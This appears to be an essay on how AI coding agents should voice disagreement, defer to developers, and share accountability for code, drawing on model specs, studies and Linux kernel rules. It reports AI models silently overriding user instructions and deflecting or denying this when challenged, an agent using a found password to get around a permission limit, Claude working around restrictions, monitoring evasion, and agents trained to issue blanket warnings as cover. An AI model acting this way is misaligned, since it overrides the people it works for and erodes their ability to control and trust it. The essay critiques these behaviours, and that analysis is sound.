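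The new version is much more explicit about disagreement. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, a model should flag when it disagrees with a decision, and it may point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect. It may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse." Mowshowitz sums up the policy as warning people that they are being idiots, then letting them go ahead.

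Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is similar on ordinary disagreements. Its list of good professional habits includes flagging a plan that seems mistaken while respecting the other person's final decision. Claude may also decline to take part, as a conscientious objector would, but it should be open about declining and should not hand over a deliberately weakened result while pretending otherwise.

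Mowshowitz sees a larger difference in method, with the Model Spec relying on principles and rules of action and the constitution on character and virtue. Rules should help a developer predict when an agent will go along with a decision, but character may be a better guide in cases the rules don't cover. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do when its values conflict.

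Published aims don't guarantee that a model will behave as intended. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business tasks, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or updating an internal API (an interface through which programs exchange data). A model passed if it wrote what the user requested or clearly separated its own suggestions from the draft. It failed if it weakened or changed the instructions without saying so.

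Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode the instructions in 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models together did so in 5.8%, although Gemini 4 Neon reached 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 12.4%. Most of these tasks weren't programming, and the gap was widest in areas such as law and healthcare, where a model might think it was protecting somebody. The experiment doesn't show whether Anthropic's emphasis on character contributed to the result.

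When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's overrides, Claude admitted in 75.4% of cases that it had substituted its own judgement. In another 20.0%, it deflected the question, denied the change or kept its caveats. Users who ask will therefore often learn the truth, but they have to suspect something first. Some of the changes may have been improvements, but Claude could have proposed them openly and let the user decide.

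### How far should an agent defer?

One argument for deferring to the developer is that the program belongs to them or their employer, who will have to live with the result and answer for it. Another is that the developer often has the context to know that code which looks wrong is deliberate, as in the reviews that Cynthia and colleagues studied.

Predictability matters too. Mittal and colleagues cite research by Pochampally and colleagues in which users often regretted delegating a task after an agent overstepped its authority, even when they rated the result as successful. Their regret seems reasonable, because if an agent sometimes replaces an instruction with a better idea, the developer has to check every result for such changes, even though many results have none.

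These arguments support following the developer's decision, but they don't justify the agent staying silent before the developer decides. The argument from context even favours speaking up, because the developer can't supply the missing context unless the agent explains its concern.

Deference also has limits. Owning a program gives a developer authority over its code, but not over its users' money. An ugly method name inconveniences the team, but charging customers twice harms people who have no part in the conversation.

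Irreversible actions need more care because the usual way to fix a bad decision is to reverse it. But irreversibility alone isn't a good reason for the agent to decline. A developer may permanently delete their own test data, and the agent only needs to make sure they know what they are deleting. The agent has a strong case for declining when it has good evidence that the action would seriously harm other people and that the damage would be hard to repair. If it only suspects this, it should look for evidence first, because a mistaken refusal can also hurt customers, for example by delaying an urgent fix.

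An agent that declines withholds only its own help, and the developer can still type the command or ask a colleague to do it. This limits the damage from a mistaken refusal, but it also means declining can't protect customers from a determined developer. That protection has to come from elsewhere, such as a company rule that two people must approve any bulk payment.

### Getting around a restriction

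An agent can object and still leave the decision with the developer, but if it gets around a restriction, it has made the decision itself, even if it explains its reasons well afterwards. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Suppose an agent needs to check whether a customer has already paid, but it doesn't have permission to read the payment company's live records. It finds a colleague's password in an old settings file and uses it to look. The agent is trying to help, and the answer may be useful. But it has bypassed a limit without asking the developer, who may have set it for a reason unrelated to this customer, such as a privacy law.

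Mowshowitz writes that under the new Model Spec, a model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, so the agent also couldn't have a second agent fetch the record. Mittal and colleagues described 23 failures to users, who rated bypassing a security control the most severe on average, at 4.24 out of 5. It also made them significantly less willing to delegate again. Five of the 17 people who rated it said they had experienced it. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of their sessions.

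Sometimes the restriction is a mistake, and an agent that respects it gets stuck. If this happens overnight, the developer may lose hours of work. The agent can reduce the loss by reporting which permission it needs and continuing with any work that doesn't require it. A developer who finds the same request every morning can change the permission.

### From objection to decision

Take the earlier request to run a script that resends all of yesterday's unanswered payments, and suppose there are 200 of them.

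The agent reads the script but doesn't run it. It objects that some of the customers may already have paid and that the payment company's one-minute rule won't catch the repeat charges. The developer answers that 200 orders are waiting in the warehouse and tells the agent to go ahead.

The agent learns from the developer's answer that waiting also harms customers, but the answer doesn't show that the agent's objection is wrong. Repeating the warning more strongly would achieve little, so the agent asks for permission to look up the 200 requests in the payment company's records, which it can do without changing anything. The developer agrees, and three minutes later they know that 140 customers have paid and 60 haven't. The developer decides to release the 140 orders and resend the other 60 requests.

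The developer might instead refuse the check and insist on sending everything. The agent doesn't yet know that anyone has paid, but double charges are likely and would be hard to reverse. It should decline to run the script, say why, and leave the script as it is. If it quietly added a line to skip customers who have paid, it would protect them, but the developer would believe that all 200 requests had gone out. The case for declining would be stronger if the developer had seen the list and still wanted to charge all 200. At an average of €40 per order, 140 customers would lose a total of €5,600.

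They may also disagree about where to put the code for the new check. The agent prefers a separate file, and the developer wants it inside the script. Nobody outside the team will notice the difference, and moving the code later would take a few minutes. The agent can give its reason once and then put the code where the developer wants it.

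## Who answers for the code?

If a script charges 140 customers twice, somebody has to refund them and explain why it happened. A coding agent can draft an apology, but it loses nothing if the customers leave.

In a pair of programmers, the partner who catches mistakes also helps write the code and shares responsibility for it. An AI agent can catch mistakes and write code without sharing that responsibility.

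| | Two programmers | Developer and coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who catches defects | Both | Both, if the developer still reads the code |
| Who writes the code | Both | Mostly the agent |
| Who must explain it | Both | The developer, perhaps with the agent's help |
| Who bears the consequences | Both, and their employer | The developer, the employer and the agent's vendor |

### Shared ownership and pair pressure

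Extreme Programming makes the whole team responsible for the program. Under its rule of collective ownership, any programmer may change any part of the code, so nobody has an excuse to ignore a defect just because a colleague wrote it. Williams and Kessler apply the same idea to a pair with their rule that partners own everything together and may not blame each other.

These are rules for how partners should behave, not evidence that they follow them. Even two people can share responsibility in name only. Hugh, who typed what his senior colleague Ilya dictated, was a co-author of that code but would probably have struggled to explain it.

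Williams and Kessler also describe "pair pressure", the way partners keep each other working carefully because neither wants to let the other down. Researchers can check this claim because it is about behaviour, but Williams and Kessler's evidence was largely anecdotal.

Chong and Siino offer more independent support, suggesting that pair programmers returned from interruptions sooner partly because they felt obliged to their partners. On the solo team, a programmer called Paul opened a link to a music video while his program was building, and two colleagues came to his cubicle to watch. On the pair team, one partner usually sat and waited for such a process to finish.

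But Chong and Siino interpreted what they saw as obligation, and their paper contains other explanations. The pairs worked in an open room where the whole team could see who was working. A partner who carried on constantly reminded the other of the task. Pair programmers also talked to each other all day, so they may have had less need to look for company. An agent could provide the reminder and perhaps some of the conversation, but few people would feel bad about keeping it waiting.

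### Accountability without a colleague

Pair pressure is one form of a more general effect. *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024), an interview study, describes how colleagues' shared expectations create a "bond of answerability". Engineers feel they owe their colleagues good work because they expect good work in return.

In *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) looked at what happens to this bond when a language model reviews the code. They first interviewed 16 software engineers and found four things that made them feel accountable for quality: personal standards, professional integrity, pride in the code and reputation. Then they ran four focus groups of five or six people. Each group spent an hour reviewing code together and another hour on a review by a language model.

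When colleagues reviewed the code, responsibility for its quality passed from the author to the group. Review by the model disrupted this shift, and Alami and colleagues conclude that "one cannot be accountable to an LLM". The model's review always came after the colleagues' review, so tiredness or the contrast with the first hour may have affected how people reacted.

Their conclusion also doesn't mean that engineers stop caring. Of the four motives, only reputation plainly needs an audience. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), one engineer did feel accountable when dealing with a model, and the study describes a shift from obligation to colleagues towards obligation to one's own standards. That may be enough for a conscientious developer who isn't under pressure, but it is probably less reliable when the developer is tired or rushed, which is when a waiting colleague would help.

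The agent has no job or reputation to protect. A team can stop using a careless agent, but this punishes the vendor, and the agent's behaviour changes only if the vendor changes it. So responsibility for the code falls entirely on people, though not only on the developer. The developer can explain why the shop needed payment retries. The employer decides how much code each person must review and whether code may go live unread. The vendor trained the agent, and a single developer can hardly answer for a habit of silent compliance that affects thousands of users. How they would divide the cost of a failure depends on their contracts and local law.

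### Didn't programmers always answer for their tools?

An obvious reply is that accountability never required two people. Solo programmers have always answered for their code, and nobody blames a compiler, the program that turns readable code into machine instructions, for a bad design. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), the creator of Linux made a similar comparison in October 2026, when he sarcastically suggested banning compilers too, so that developers would have to prove they understood their programs by writing them in assembly code.

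The reply is right that responsibility requires only one person. Using an agent removes a partner's pressure only if the agent replaces a colleague, because a developer who used to work alone had no partner.

The comparison with compilers is weaker because a compiler follows the code it receives, while an agent may choose the design. A developer who knows what their code means rarely needs to read the compiler's output. Torvalds also treated understanding as the condition for using any tool. Developers might not meet that condition when an agent does most of the work, as with the students who couldn't answer questions about programs an agent had written for them.

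"Solo" programmers also often had a second accountable person, the colleague who reviewed their code before it became part of the project. If that review disappears too, the comparison with the past no longer holds.

### Twice the code for the same reviewers

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company where this kind of review became much thinner. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before merging it into the project. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

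The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. Over the same period, the company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | By the end |
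| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Even when a person reviewed the code, they commented less often, in about 31% of cases instead of 44%. The typical reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code carefully.

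The code didn't obviously get worse. Reverts (pull requests that undo earlier changes) made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before, but the number per developer still rose about 1.4 times because there was so much more code. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones, though developers weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

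A low revert rate is limited evidence that people are fulfilling this duty well, because teams may not notice a mistake, or may repair it instead of reverting the change. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and interpret the result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The study also covered only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets.

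The reviewers were still checking AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and were just as likely to get a human review. The reviewers seem to have been short of time for all code, whether or not AI wrote it. The employer had set the target and later in the study began to approve some changes automatically, so it would be unfair to hold the developer alone responsible for a defect that got through.

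Studies of open-source projects differ on how often code written with AI gets reviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people together with AI received no review or comment from anyone but their author. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found human reviews on roughly 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few very active people may explain it. Human comments per thousand changed lines fell by about half from early 2024, for code with and without traceable AI use. The two studies probably covered very different projects.

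In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Bauer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 developers at five companies. The developers expected to spend at least as much effort on code review as before, and almost all expected language models to take an active part. Dorner and colleagues warn that the models' involvement could erode human understanding and accountability in the long run.

### Signing for an AI's code

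Linux has unusually explicit rules about who answers for AI-written code. Thousands of contributors send patches, or proposed changes, to its kernel, the core of the operating system. Each patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name. By adding it, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence.

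The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person submitting the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the code. An agent may prepare a bug report or a fix but must never send anything itself.

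A companion document in the Linux kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, adds that contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, the maintainers, who decide which patches to accept, may reject the work without a detailed review. Contributors who keep sending code they can't explain may eventually have their patches ignored.

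The kernel's developers have had much more trouble with disclosing AI help. An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation asked for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and model. In July 2026, Christian Brauner proposed replacing the names with "LLM", arguing that they gave AI companies free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet (2026), who posted the change for discussion, noted that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags before applying patches. Another developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to drop the requirement altogether because not everyone followed it and its purpose wasn't clear to him (quoted in Pinchart, 2026).

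The shorter tag was in the Linux kernel documentation by September. In October, Linuxiac reported that only about 10% of the 18,533 changes prepared for Linux 7.3 carried any such tag, although developers probably used AI much more widely. The current rules no longer call for the tag, but contributors are still asked to describe their tools and include their prompts, or a summary for longer sessions.

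Disclosing AI use helps reviewers decide how closely to look at the code, but only if contributors are honest. A sign-off names a responsible person even if the contributor hides the AI use. It can't ensure that this person understands the code, so reviewers still have to ask questions.

### When a developer overrides a sound objection

Suppose the agent objects to the payment retries before adding them. It writes a short test in which one slow order produces two charges. The developer answers that the payment company discards repeated requests and tells the agent to go ahead. A colleague approves the change without comment. Three weeks later, the payment company is slow for an afternoon and 90 customers pay twice. The company discards only identical requests, and the shop's code puts a different timestamp in each one.

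A developer who overrules the agent's objection answers for the resulting code, whether or not the objection was recorded, because the developer had the right to make that decision. The colleague who approved the change shares some of the responsibility, as does the employer if it gave that colleague forty other changes to review the same day.

A saved record would change how the team explains the double charges. Without one, the developer might honestly remember only that the agent wrote the retries, and the team might conclude that the agent made a mistake. With the objection, the test and the developer's answer, the team can see that the developer relied on a half-remembered rule, and they can write the full rule down. The test also shows how the double charges happened, so the team doesn't have to work that out.

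The record could do even more good if the reviewer sees it before the failure. The colleague might have known about the times in the requests but had no reason to think of them. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a review of research, recommends documenting decisions made with AI in commit messages or design records. An overruled objection belongs there too, because the reviewer probably won't see it if it exists only in the developer's chat history.

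Records can also be unfair to the developer. In the earlier example of 100 requests, 9 of the agent's 15 objections were false alarms. Suppose the developer overrules all nine false alarms and one sound objection. Nine of those ten decisions were correct, but after a failure people will read about the one that was wrong.

A developer who knows this may start accepting objections to be safe. If each false alarm leads to 20 minutes of needless changes, accepting all nine wastes three hours. Nobody investigates wasted hours as they would a double payment, so a fair record would also include the false alarms, whether the developer accepted or rejected them.

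### Warnings as cover

Suppose 10 of 100 requests are flawed. An agent that objected to all 100 would have warned about all 10, so after any failure the developer would be on record as having ignored a warning. But only 10% of the objections would be right, and because the agent objected to everything, the developer couldn't use its objections to tell which requests were flawed.

A nervous employee might do this to protect their job, and training could produce the same behaviour in an agent. If a vendor rewards an agent for having warned the user before a failure and doesn't penalise false alarms, the agent's best strategy is to warn about everything. The vendor also has a reason to want these warnings on record, because they make failures look like the user's fault.

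People would have to read all these warnings. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after open-source projects adopted Copilot's automatic reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. This suggests that an AI reviewer can add to people's work. It doesn't show that the reviewer was commenting to avoid blame, since some of the comments were probably useful.

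The Linux kernel's rules for AI-generated bug reports suggest a remedy. An agent that finds a non-trivial bug must try to build a reproducer, a small demonstration that triggers the bug, and must stop if the bug turns out not to be real. It must also state what it couldn't test. According to the documentation, maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports, many of which are wrong.

A team could apply the same standard to objections. The agent's test of the slow order would qualify, while a general remark that payment code can be risky would not. Some serious doubts can't be tested, such as whether a contract allows the shop to store certain data, but the agent should still raise them and name the person who could settle them. The vendor or the team could count how often each kind of objection proves right, so that an agent gains nothing by warning about everything.
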